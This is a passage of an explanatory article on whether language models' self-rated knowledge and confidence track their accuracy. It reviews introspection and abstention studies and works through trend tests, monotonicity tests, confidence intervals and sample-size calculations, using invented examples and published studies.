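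Training can bring some of the hidden information into the ratings. Cacioli had Gemma answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then trained it to state high confidence on questions it usually got right and low confidence on those it usually got wrong. On new questions, the AUROC of its ratings rose to 0.774, but its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli's first attempt, which was preregistered, trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was right. That left almost no examples of low confidence, and the ratings got slightly worse. The successful version was a second attempt, so it still needs to be replicated.

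A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may be detecting how famous the subject is. The hidden states for a question about a blockbuster film presumably differ from those for one about a forgotten film, and the model is more likely to be right about the blockbuster. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden states also contain information that another model's lack. They trained probes to predict one model's errors from a different model's hidden states. If these probes work as well as probes trained on the model's own hidden states, the signal probably comes from the question.

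Over all questions, the model's own hidden states had little or no advantage. But the two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed usually predicted the other's success too. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The fame of the subject can't explain such a difference by itself, because both models faced the same question. On this subset, the model's own hidden states predicted its errors about 5% better for factual questions but still had no advantage in mathematics.

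The size of this advantage is uncertain. On these questions, any sign of the other model's success is misleading, so its hidden states look less useful than they are. But this could only happen if a model's hidden states contained some information about its own success that the two models don't share. Models therefore seem to have a small amount of private information about their own success, at least on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether stated ratings reflect this information.

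### Acting on confidence

A model may also use information about itself without reporting it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then was given them again with an option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on the full set.

The best predictor of abstaining was the model's confidence in the first round, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the options. The researchers also scored how closely each question matched text that a search could retrieve, which was the closest the study came to measuring fame. That score did not significantly improve the prediction once they accounted for confidence. Directly changing the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower confidence moved abstention between 7.0% and 66.5%. Stated confidence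 also predicted abstention in all four models they analysed, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than the calculated confidence did.

This is good evidence that confidence affects what models do, but it does not show where the confidence comes from. Some of that confidence could still come from recognising a famous name.

In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know ...?*, a report on work in progress, models could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. A model with perfect self-knowledge would score 1 by passing the teammate exactly the questions it had got wrong in an earlier test. The highest score was 0.32. Even that may overstate self-knowledge, because a model can partly guess how hard a question is from features such as its length. Several models still showed some self-knowledge after the researchers controlled for such features.

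Other experiments use invented facts, which cannot be famous. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, researchers trained models on the diaries of invented people, with one to eight entries per diary, and then asked for all of one person's entries. Small models produced a random number of entries, but large enough models learned to produce the right number. All the models were small by current standards and had been trained on the same task with other diarists. They were not asked to state how much they knew, so the result concerns recall more than self-rating.

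*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences. The models' reports of how much weight they gave each feature correlated (0.54 and 0.50) with the weights that drove their choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights from common sense. But the training may have taught the models a fact about their preferences that they could repeat without examining how they made any particular choice.

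The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for such privileged access mixed. In one study it covers, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Comparing equally famous subjects

To separate knowledge from fame, a researcher can compare equally famous subjects and check whether the model's self-rating still predicts accuracy. In the following invented example, a model answers one question about each of 800 species.

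| Species | Rated Limited | Rated Extensive |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 90 of 100 right (90%) | 270 of 300 right (90%) |
| Obscure | 210 of 300 right (70%) | 70 of 100 right (70%) |
| All | 300 of 400 right (75%) | 340 of 400 right (85%) |

Across all species, accuracy rises by ten points from Limited to Extensive, more than in the bacterial study. But it doesn't rise among the famous species or among the obscure ones. The rating predicts accuracy only because the model rated famous species Extensive more often and was also more accurate on them. If the rating reflected the model's own knowledge, accuracy would also rise within each group.

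Münch and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their published species list includes the search counts, so someone could sort the species into bands with similar counts and calculate each model's accuracy by rating within each band. The bands would have to be narrow, because in a band from 1,000 to 100,000 results, the species rated Extensive would probably have counts near the top, and fame could still make accuracy rise with the rating. Search counts only roughly measure what a model has read, so some of this problem would remain even in narrow bands, and a small rise would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

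Another model's ratings can serve as the comparison instead. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with access to its own state should report on it better than another model with the same outside information. If GPT-4 has such access, its ratings of the bacteria should predict its own errors better than Claude's ratings do. This test needs no measure of fame, because both models rate the same species, and they disagree often enough to make it possible. A fair comparison would have to account for how often each model uses each label and for the possibility that one model is better at judging which species are hard.

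If the ratings failed both tests, they could still help a curator decide which answers to check first, since answers about famous species would still be more likely to be correct on average. But search counts could give the same help, and the ratings wouldn't show a particular model's gaps, such as a well-known species that it confuses with a relative.

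## How does a trend test work, and what does a significant result show?

Münch and colleagues used a trend test to obtain the z of 5.02 for the rise in accuracy from Limited to Extensive. A trend test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that accuracy is the same in every knowledge group. The z is the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the average expected under that hypothesis. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a rise at least this strong if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a limit, usually 0.05, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the trend significant.

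A trend test uses the order of the groups, so it detects a steady rise more easily than a general test for differences between groups, which ignores order. Which trend test to use depends on whether the data are right and wrong answers, scores such as balanced accuracy, or scores from the same models in every group.

### Right and wrong answers: the Cochran–Armitage test

Suppose a model rates its knowledge of 800 species and then answers one question about each.

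| Rating | Score | Right answers | Accuracy | Expected if accuracy were equal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1 | 210 of 300 | 70% | 222.75 | −12.75 |
| Moderate | 2 | 304 of 400 | 76% | 297 | +7 |
| Extensive | 3 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 74.25 | +5.75 |

The model is right on 594 of the 800 questions, or 74.25%, and the expected numbers apply that rate to each group. The Cochran–Armitage test multiplies each difference by the group's score and adds the results:

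T = 1 × (−12.75) + 2 × 7 + 3 × 5.75 = 18.5

If accuracy were equal in all groups, T would be zero on average. With p for the overall accuracy, n for the size of each group, x for its score and N for the total number of answers, the variance of T is:

p(1 − p) × [Σnx² − (Σnx)²/N] = 0.7425 × 0.2575 × (2,800 − 1,400²/800) = 66.9

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 8.18, so z = 18.5/8.18 = 2.26. The one-sided p-value is 0.012, and the two-sided p-value, which also counts equally strong downward trends, is 0.024.

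The scores 1, 2 and 3 treat the two steps between groups as equally large. *A nonparametric alternative to the Cochran-Armitage trend test* (Manning, Ku and colleagues, 2023) explains that the test fits a straight line to the groups' proportions, and that researchers may use any scores that never decrease and end higher than they start. Scores of 0, 1 and 1 compare Limited with the other two groups combined, and give z = 2.13 here. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 compare Extensive with the other two, and give z = 1.41, which is not significant. Trying several sets of scores and reporting the best one produces extra false positives, so researchers should choose the scores before they see the results.

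### Comparing pairs: the Jonckheere–Terpstra test

Balanced accuracy is a percentage for a whole set of answers, so the Cochran–Armitage formula doesn't apply to it. Here are nine invented balanced accuracies, one for each of three models in each of three knowledge groups.

| Model | Limited | Moderate | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| B | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| C | 83% | 86% | 90% |

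The Jonckheere–Terpstra test compares every value with every value in a higher group. A pair counts as 1 if the value in the higher group is larger, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that all groups have the same distribution, and the alternative is that values tend to be larger in higher groups.

Of the 27 pairs in the table, 18 count as 1. Under the null hypothesis, the expected count is half the pairs, or 13.5. Without ties, the variance is [N²(2N + 3) − Σn²(2n + 3)]/72, where N is now the total number of values and n the number in each group. Here the variance is 20.25, so the standard deviation is 4.5 and z = 1.0. With so few values, counting the possible arrangements is better than relying on z. Of the 1,680 ways to distribute nine different values over three groups of three, 326 give a count of 18 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.19.

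The Jonckheere–Terpstra test also works on right and wrong answers, although ties then require a longer variance formula, which Manning and colleagues give. For the 800 answers above, z is 2.28, almost the same as with Cochran–Armitage, because on such data the Jonckheere–Terpstra test is practically a Cochran–Armitage test whose scores come from the group sizes. The scores are the three groups' average positions when all 800 species are ordered by rating, which here are 150.5, 500.5 and 750.5. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test also amounts to a test of whether AUROC differs from 0.5.

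Manning and colleagues compared the two tests on simulated genetic data, in which the ordered groups were people with zero, one or two copies of a gene variant. Jonckheere–Terpstra detected the effect more often when one copy raised the risk of disease as much as two. Cochran–Armitage with evenly spaced scores detected it more often when the risk rose only in people with two copies. This may be because few people have two copies of a rare variant, which puts the Jonckheere–Terpstra scores for the groups with one and two copies close together. With self-ratings, Jonckheere–Terpstra would similarly have trouble detecting a rise in accuracy that occurs only in a small Extensive group.

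### The same models in every group: Page's test

Every model in the table of nine values improves at both steps, but the Jonckheere–Terpstra test for a trend is not significant. The test compares values across models, such as model C's Limited value with model A's Extensive value, so the large differences between models hide the small, regular rise within each.

Page's test compares each model only with itself. Each model forms a block, a set of values that belong together. The test ranks the groups within each block from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks for each group, and multiplies each sum by the group's position:

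L = 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 9 = 42

That is the highest possible value for three models and three groups. Under the null hypothesis, all orders within a block are equally likely. A block of three has six possible orders, so the probability that all three models show a perfect rise by chance is (1/6)³, or 1 in 216. This gives a p-value of 0.005, compared with 0.19 for the same nine numbers without blocks.

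For larger tables with b blocks and k groups, L has a mean of bk(k + 1)²/4 and a variance of bk²(k + 1)²(k − 1)/144 under the null hypothesis, if there are no ties within a block.

### Correlations and regression

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, such as species ranked by rating and by accuracy. Kendall's correlation counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, so it is closely related to the Jonckheere–Terpstra count. The null hypothesis for both is no association. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of a right answer change with the rating, and its null hypothesis is that they don't change. In the example of 800 answers, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.3 per step. Ordinal logistic regression handles outcomes with more than two ordered levels, such as wrong, partly right and right. The main advantage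 of regression is that a researcher can add other factors, such as the model or the fame of the species. However, if the ratings are entered as 1, 2 and 3, the regression assumes that each step changes the odds by the same factor and can't test whether this is true.

### A higher z although accuracy falls at the top

Suppose a different model gives the same numbers of ratings but has these results.

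| Rating | Score | Right answers | Accuracy | Expected if accuracy were equal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1 | 180 of 300 | 60% | 218.25 | −38.25 |
| Moderate | 2 | 332 of 400 | 83% | 291 | +41 |
| Extensive | 3 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 72.75 | −2.75 |

The Cochran–Armitage sum is now −38.25 + 82 − 8.25 = 35.5. Dividing it by its standard deviation of 8.33 gives z = 4.26, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.00001. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test gives a higher z of 4.82.

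Both tests give much stronger evidence of a trend than in the 70–76–80% example, even though accuracy drops by 13 points from Moderate to Extensive. The large rise from Limited to Moderate outweighs this drop because those two groups contain 700 answers, while the Extensive group contains only 100. Rejecting "no difference" is correct, because accuracy clearly differs between the groups and is higher overall at higher ratings. But this does not show that accuracy rises at every step. Keeping only the Extensive answers would lower accuracy from 72.75% to 70%.

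A trend test can also miss a strong pattern if a rise and a fall cancel out. Beisser, Grohme and colleagues (2012), in *Integrated pathway modules using time-course metabolic profiles and EST data*, studied tardigrades, tiny animals that survive drying out, and expected many substances in their bodies to build up during drying and decline afterwards. In simulated series with such a peak in the middle, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test did not detect the peak, but an umbrella test, which tests for a rise up to a given point followed by a fall, did. They could fix the turning point in advance because they knew when all the animals had dried out. When testing a model's accuracy across levels of self-rated knowledge, choosing the turning point after looking at the accuracies would make a false positive more likely.

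### Does accuracy rise at every step?

The simplest check is to estimate each step separately, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Step | 70–76–80% example | 60–83–70% example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to Moderate | +6 points (−0.7 to 12.7) | +23 points (16.3 to 29.7) |
| Moderate to Extensive | +4 points (−4.9 to 12.9) | −13 points (−22.7 to −3.3) |

For each interval, the null hypothesis is that the two neighbouring groups have the same accuracy. The intervals show the fall from 83% to 70% in the 60–83–70% example. In the 70–76–80% example, they show that neither increase is clear by itself, although the trend across all three groups is significant.

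Isotonic regression finds the set of accuracies closest to the data that never falls from one group to the next. It leaves 70, 76 and 80% unchanged, but merges the top two groups of the other example into one with 402 of 500 right, giving 60, 80.4 and 80.4%. It has no null hypothesis, and it can't test whether accuracy falls because it assumes that accuracy doesn't fall. However, the distance between the data and the fitted values measures how far the data depart from that assumption.

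Order-restricted tests, which go back to work by Bartholomew in 1959, use such fits. In their classic form, the null hypothesis is that all groups have equal accuracy, and the alternative is that accuracy never falls and rises at least once. The test would also reject the null hypothesis in the 60–83–70% example, because the fitted values of 60, 80.4 and 80.4% are far from equal.

Other tests use the monotonic relation as the null hypothesis, so a significant result is evidence of a fall. Sen (2025), in *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests for Shape Constraints*, applies such a test to predictions from finance, such as that investors earn more on longer-term government debt. For US Treasury bills from 1973 to 2001, the basic version of the test found evidence against a steady increase only at the longest terms. In a separate analysis of shares, many apparent falls were not significant.

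A test of this type gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the 60–83–70% example, so the data are evidence against both equal accuracy and a monotonic relation. In the 70–76–80% example, observed accuracy never falls, so the test can't reject a monotonic relation. The true accuracies could still fall, since the interval for the last step includes a fall of almost five points.

The Patton–Timmermann test, also from finance, is meant to show that a relation rises. Its statistic is the smallest step, which is +4 points in one example and −13 in the other. Romano and Wolf point out in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns* that the test's null hypothesis is a flat or falling relation and its alternative is a strictly rising one. A relation that rises and then falls fits neither hypothesis, and in that case the test can wrongly find a strict rise.

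The problem is that the smallest step is compared with what chance would produce if all groups were equally accurate. In that case, at least one step would be negative most of the time, so even a small positive minimum looks unusual. But if true accuracy jumps at one step and stays level at the other, only the level step is likely to be negative. With three equally noisy groups, a test at the 5% level would then wrongly find a strict rise in about a third of cases.

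A safer procedure runs a one-sided test on each step and concludes that accuracy rises at every step only if all the tests are significant. Its null hypothesis is that at least one step is not a rise. In the 70–76–80% example, the p-values are 0.04 and 0.19, so the procedure doesn't establish a rise at every step, even though the observed percentages rise at both.

Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration error, which measures how closely the order of answers by confidence matches their order by expected accuracy. For each confidence level, it compares the share of answers with at least that confidence to the share with at least the expected accuracy at that level. The error is the average gap between the two shares, so it is zero when the two orders agree. For a continuous score that carries no information about accuracy, its true value is ½.

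Huang and colleagues estimate rank-calibration error by sorting answers into bins of equal size and comparing each bin's rank by confidence with its rank by accuracy. If the knowledge groups are used as bins, accuracies of 70%, 76% and 80% give an error of zero. Accuracies of 60%, 83% and 70% give an error of 0.31, because the Moderate group is more accurate than the Extensive group. The error would be the same if accuracy fell by 0.1 points between those two groups instead of 13, because only the order counts. Rank-calibration error is a measure and has no null hypothesis. If three equally large groups had the same true accuracy, their measured accuracies would still be in rising order about one time in six, giving an error of zero by chance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly analysed the statistical behaviour of their estimate.

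| Method | Null hypothesis | A significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran–Armitage, Jonckheere–Terpstra | All groups are equal | An overall rise |
| Page | All orders within a block are equally likely | An overall rise within blocks |
| Interval for one step | These two groups are equal | A difference at this step |
| Classic order-restricted test | All groups are equal | At least one rise, assuming no falls |
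| Test of a monotonic relation | Accuracy never falls | A fall somewhere |
| Patton–Timmermann | Accuracy is flat or falling | A rise at every step, assuming no mixture of rises and falls |
| One-sided test of every step | At least one step is not a rise | A rise at every step |
| Isotonic regression, rank-calibration error | None | – |

Results from real models show that a trend can be significant even when the measured rate falls at some steps. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a more desirable outcome than the last. Models chose between each statement and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model with consistent preferences should choose a more desirable statement at least as often as a less desirable one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test was significant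 in 77.2% of the comparisons between a ladder and an alternative, but in only 59.5% did the rate of choosing the ladder's statement never fall as the statements became more desirable. For GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning, the figures were 86.1% and 25.3%.

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the opposite pattern, with significant trends in 58.0% of comparisons and no falls in 80.1%. Its rates changed little from one statement to the next, and a flat curve has neither falls nor a trend. Counting falls is a strict test, because a single different choice out of 20 can break the order. Many of the falls were probably small, since isotonic regression fitted the rates closely (an average R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit).

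### Values that depend on one another

The calculations for the 800 answers assumed that the answers were independent. Suppose they came from 80 species with ten questions each. All ten answers about a species would carry the same rating, and a model that confuses the species with a relative might get several of them wrong. If the correlation between two answers about the same species were just 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The z in the 70–76–80% example would fall from 2.26 to 1.64, and the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.012 to about 0.05.

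Ignoring dependence therefore exaggerates the evidence here, whereas it hid a trend in the table of nine balanced accuracies. A test that ignores dependence usually overstates the evidence when values within a group move together. If the same models appear in every group, differences between models usually make the test understate the evidence.

The p-values from Ajayi and colleagues' trend tests may be too small. The 20 choices per pair were ten repetitions in each order of presentation, all at temperature zero, which makes a model's replies nearly the same each time. Ten nearly identical replies contain little more information than one, but the Jonckheere–Terpstra test counts them as ten independent observations.

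*Permutation tests for experimental data* (Holt and Sullivan, 2023) describes a cautious remedy for dependent values from experimental economics, averaging them until the remaining units are plausibly independent. If eight groups of people each take part in ten markets, averaging within each group gives eight values instead of 80. The resulting sample is very small, and standard formulas may fail for it.

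A permutation test avoids those formulas. Holt and Sullivan illustrate it with seven trading sessions, three in which traders received extra cash and four in which they received extra shares. The average share price was higher in every cash session than in any of the others. If the treatment made no difference, any three of the seven prices were equally likely to come from the cash sessions. There are 35 such combinations and the observed one is the most extreme, so the one-sided p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. One other combination is at least as extreme in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/35, or 0.057. The result is significant only if the researchers had committed to one direction in advance, which they could defend because they had designed the experiment to test whether extra cash raises prices.

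When the data form blocks, the test shuffles values only within each block. For example, the 1-in-216 calculation for Page's test reordered each model's three accuracies without exchanging values between models.

### Two tests of the same 40 questions

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ran both a blocked and an unblocked trend test on the same data. They rated how well supported a model's recommendation is by checking whether it changes. The rating is "No Warrant" if the recommendation changes when the question is repeated or reworded, "Conditional" if it changes in a narrower context, "Basic" if it changes only in a broader or related context, and "Strong" if it never changes. To check the ratings, they used ten sets of four questions, each with one question meant for each level. Experts had written or reviewed the sets beforehand.

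With the levels coded from 0 to 3, these are the results for four of the six models.

| Model | Mean rating, from questions meant as No Warrant to Strong | Page's test, p | Jonckheere–Terpstra, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3, 1.5, 2.2, 3.0 | < 0.001 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 2.4 | 0.004 | 0.0011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.7 | 0.035 | 0.0058 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.0, 0.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.208 | 0.0504 |

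Page's test treats each set as a block, whereas the Jonckheere–Terpstra test ignores the sets. Both tests gave significant results for the same five models, and Vardi and Sedoc conclude that the sets don't affect the main finding. The two tests gave very different p-values for GPT-4.1-nano, but not necessarily because the Jonckheere–Terpstra test leaves out the blocks.

The published figures let us check the reported p-value of 0.0504. GPT-4.1-nano's recommendations received a rating of No Warrant on 36 questions and Strong on four. The means imply that two of those four questions were meant as Basic and two as Strong. There are 91,390 ways to place four Strong ratings among 40 questions, and 4,635 of them produce a Jonckheere–Terpstra count at least as high as the observed one. That is 5.07%, which agrees with the reported value if Vardi and Sedoc estimated it from random shuffles.

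Shuffling only within the sets, and recalculating Page's L each time, gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on which sets contained the four Strong ratings. Restricting the shuffles this way therefore changes the result little. The figure of 0.208 is about what the standard version of Page's test gives for this L, but that version assumes that no two ratings in a set are equal, and almost all of GPT-4.1-nano's are. These ties account for most of the gap between 0.208 and the p-values from shuffling. Ties may also explain much of the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose mean rating was below 1 at three of the four levels.

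Vardi and Sedoc also measured how far the ratings were from the intended levels, and shuffled the intended levels within each set 100,000 times. This gave p = 0.043 for GPT-4.1-nano. The difference between 0.043 and 0.0504 means little, even though only the first is below 0.05. All the evidence for this model comes from four questions, and moving one or two of them to another level would change whether the result is significant.

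### What the z of 5.02 depends on

The bacterial study's test probably used one value for each model, trait and knowledge group. With 22 models, nine traits and three groups, that would give at most 594 values, though the minimum group sizes must have removed some. The values depend on one another in two ways, which have opposite effects.

If each combination of model and trait appears in all three groups, the large differences between traits add noise, as the differences between models did in the table of nine values. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test would then give p-values that are too large, and Page's test with each combination as a block would correct this.

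On the other hand, all the models classified the same species, and Münch and colleagues scored them against the same labels. If well-studied species are easier for one model, they are probably easier for the others, so 22 models that improve on the same trait are not 22 independent confirmations. This would make the test's p-value too small, and the published summary doesn't show which effect is larger.

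A rough check is to treat each trait as a single observation. The correlation between rating and accuracy was positive for eight of the nine traits with enough data. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, the probability of eight or more being positive would be 10/512, or about 0.02. This is much weaker evidence than the reported p-value, but it still suggests that accuracy rises with rating. The check ignores the strength of each correlation, and the traits are not fully independent because they belong to the same species.

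A better test would shuffle the ratings among species, keeping each species' ratings from all 22 models together and leaving the trait answers in place. This would preserve the similarities between models and between traits, and break only the link between ratings and accuracy. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times on the published data would show how often chance produces a rise as strong as the observed one.

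That the reported p-value appears to be one-sided matters less, because doubling it for a two-sided test would not change the conclusion.

A bigger problem is the wording of the conclusion. Münch and colleagues write that they used the test to evaluate whether performance "increases monotonically", but the 60–83–70% example shows that z can be high even when accuracy falls at one step. Their three averages do rise at both steps. The test supports the claim that accuracy tends to be higher in higher knowledge groups. Checking whether it rises from Moderate to Extensive for a particular model and trait requires a confidence interval for the difference between those two groups.

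### Significance and size

If the 70–76–80% example had ten times as many answers and the same percentages, z would be 7.15 instead of 2.26, but the rise from Limited to Extensive would still be ten points. A high z can come from a large effect, a large number of answers or both, so researchers should report the difference in accuracy and its interval alongside the p-value. For the original 800 answers, the interval for the ten-point rise runs from 0.6 to 19.4 points.

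That trend is significant, but the rating poorly predicts whether an individual answer is right. The AUROC is 0.55, barely above chance, and the correlation between an answer's score (1, 2 or 3) and its correctness is only 0.08. The correlation between the same scores and the three group accuracies is 0.99, because averaging within groups removes nearly all the variation between answers and leaves three points close to a straight line.

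The average correlation of 0.75 in the bacterial study is also calculated from accuracies for whole groups of species. It measures how consistently those accuracies rise with the rating, and the correlation for single answers could be far lower. The seven-point difference between the Limited and Extensive averages better indicates how much accuracy improves with a higher rating.

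## How many answers does each knowledge group need?

A model that is right 80% of the time will get three or fewer out of five questions right about one time in four. Five answers are too few to estimate a model's accuracy well, so researchers often leave out groups below a minimum size, such as the 30 and 250 in the bacterial study. These minimums are largely conventions. In the same study, Münch and colleagues require 25 scored answers per cell to compare branches of the bacterial family tree, and 100 per trait before a model counts towards an overall average.

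### What 30 or 250 answers tell us

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n answers is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, the margin is 14.3 points with 30 answers and 5.0 points with 250. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

This simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a model gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true accuracy that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected result.

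| Right answers | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 65.7–94.3% | 62.7–90.5% |
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 88.6–100% |
| 80 of 100 | 72.2–87.8% | 71.1–86.7% |
| 200 of 250 | 75.0–85.0% | 74.6–84.5% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and basic Bayesian ones performed well at all four sizes. A minimum of 30 therefore doesn't make the simple formula reliable, and the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use the simple one.

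### Two spore-formers in a group of 30

Estimating balanced accuracy takes more answers than estimating plain accuracy when one class is rare. Suppose a knowledge group has 30 species, two of which form spores, and the model classifies 24 of the other 28 correctly.

| Spore-formers right | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| 1 of 2 | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| 0 of 2 | 80.0% | 42.9% |

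In a group of 30 answers with only two about spore-formers, getting one of those two wrong lowers balanced accuracy by 25 points. If the model's true accuracy is 80% in both classes, the margin of error for balanced accuracy is roughly 29 points, twice the margin for plain accuracy. With *a* answers in one class and *b* in the other, balanced accuracy is about as precise as plain accuracy measured on 4*ab*/(*a* + *b*) answers, which here is 4 × 2 × 28/30, or between seven and eight. In a group of 250 answers with 17 about spore-formers, balanced accuracy would be about as precise as plain accuracy on 63 answers, with a margin of about 10 points compared with 5 for plain accuracy on all 250.

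A separate minimum for the rarest class would be more useful than a minimum for the whole group, which does not prevent this problem. If a model spreads the eight bacterial species at biosafety level 3 over three knowledge groups, at least one group has two or fewer. In a group with two, misclassifying one of them would lower balanced accuracy by almost 17 points, even if the group contained hundreds of species from the other levels.

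### Telling two groups apart

Comparing groups takes more answers than estimating the accuracy of one. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a certain size really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

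The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a similar formula.

| True accuracies | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 47% and 80% | about 30 |
| 69% and 80% | about 240 |
| 72.6% and 79.7% | about 560 |
| 76% and 80% | about 1,700 |

The third row uses the bacterial study's averages for Limited and Extensive. Those are balanced accuracies, so uneven classes would push the number higher.

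With 250 answers per group, a test would detect the difference between 76% and 80% accuracy only 19% of the time. The measured difference would have to be at least 7.3 points to be significant, so any significant result would be at least 1.8 times the true difference of 4 points.

The often-quoted figure of 1,000 questions applies to comparing two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models. In this example, both models answer the same questions, so some of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and the scores are probabilities, which vary less than right and wrong answers. Neither advantage applies when comparing a single model's Limited species with its Extensive ones, so telling 77% from 80% would take about 2,900 answers per group.

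A trend test needs fewer answers than comparisons between neighboring groups because it tests for an overall rise in accuracy. If the true accuracies were 72.6%, 76.2% and 79.7%, a Cochran–Armitage test would need about 565 answers per group for 80% power. Comparing two neighboring groups would take 2,200 to 2,300 per group for the same power.

When the three groups are equally large, the trend test has no advantage over comparing Limited directly with Extensive, because the evenly spaced scores give the middle group no weight. The middle group matters when the top group is small. With 3,000 Limited, 800 Moderate and 100 Extensive answers and the same three accuracies, comparing Limited with Extensive has less than 50% power. Including the Moderate answers in a trend test raises the power to about 70%.

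### Two medical examinations

Total sample size matters less than the number of answers at each rating. Loson-Kawalec, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the 120 questions of a Polish specialty examination in vascular surgery (*Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*) and asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. They found no strong association between confidence and correctness.

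In *Performance of the ChatGPT-5 Language Model in Solving a Specialty Examination*, Loson-Kawalec, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) used the same scale for an examination in balneology, the medical use of baths and mineral waters. This time they found an association (p = 0.029). The examination had 118 questions after the examining body withdrew two of the original 120.

Neither model ever gave a rating below 4.

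| Examination | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular surgery, GPT-4o | 1 of 3 right (33%) | 87 of 117 right (74%) |
| Balneology, ChatGPT-5 | 21 of 37 right (57%) | 62 of 81 right (77%) |

(The vascular surgery figures follow the reported total of 88 right answers, which also fits the published test statistic. The article's question-by-question table shows 87.)

The difference in accuracy between the ratings is larger in vascular surgery, at 41 points against 20, but it depends on only three lower-rated answers, one of which was right. The Wilson interval for that accuracy runs from 6% to 79%. The article reports the result only as "p > 0.001", so readers can't tell whether it was significant at the usual level. An exact calculation gives p = 0.17, meaning that if confidence were unrelated to correctness, at least two of the three lower ratings would fall on wrong answers 17% of the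 time.

The result would have been significant only if all three answers rated 4 had been wrong (p = 0.018). In balneology, 43% of the answers rated 4 were wrong. At that rate, GPT-4o would get all three wrong about 8% of the time. The vascular surgery examination therefore had almost no power to detect a relation as strong as the one in balneology, so the two results don't conflict.

The balneology result is not very secure either. The 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from 1 to 38 points, and a common correction for small tables raises the p-value from 0.029 to 0.049. If the true difference were equal to the observed one, a second examination of the same kind would give a significant result only slightly more than half the time.

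GPT-4o's ratings were of little use for finding errors in the vascular surgery examination, since it gave 30 of its 32 wrong answers the highest confidence. These data don't establish that ChatGPT-5 is better at judging its own answers, because the two models took different examinations.

### Repeated and related answers

All these calculations assume independent answers. Related answers increase the variance by a factor called the design effect, which was 1.9 in the trend-test example with ten questions per species. If each cluster (such as one species or question) has m answers, and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect.

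In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. That gave 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in total, with a correlation of 0.258 within prompts:

design effect = 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90

effective sample size = 2,400/5.90 = 407

When answers about the same fact are correlated, the number of answers a study needs is multiplied by the design effect. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which examines errors in the notes that an AI agent keeps for itself, reports that a repeat experiment would need 97 runs per group for 80% power if the runs were independent. With ten runs per fact and a correlation of 0.077, the design effect is 1.69 and the number rises to 164 runs per group.

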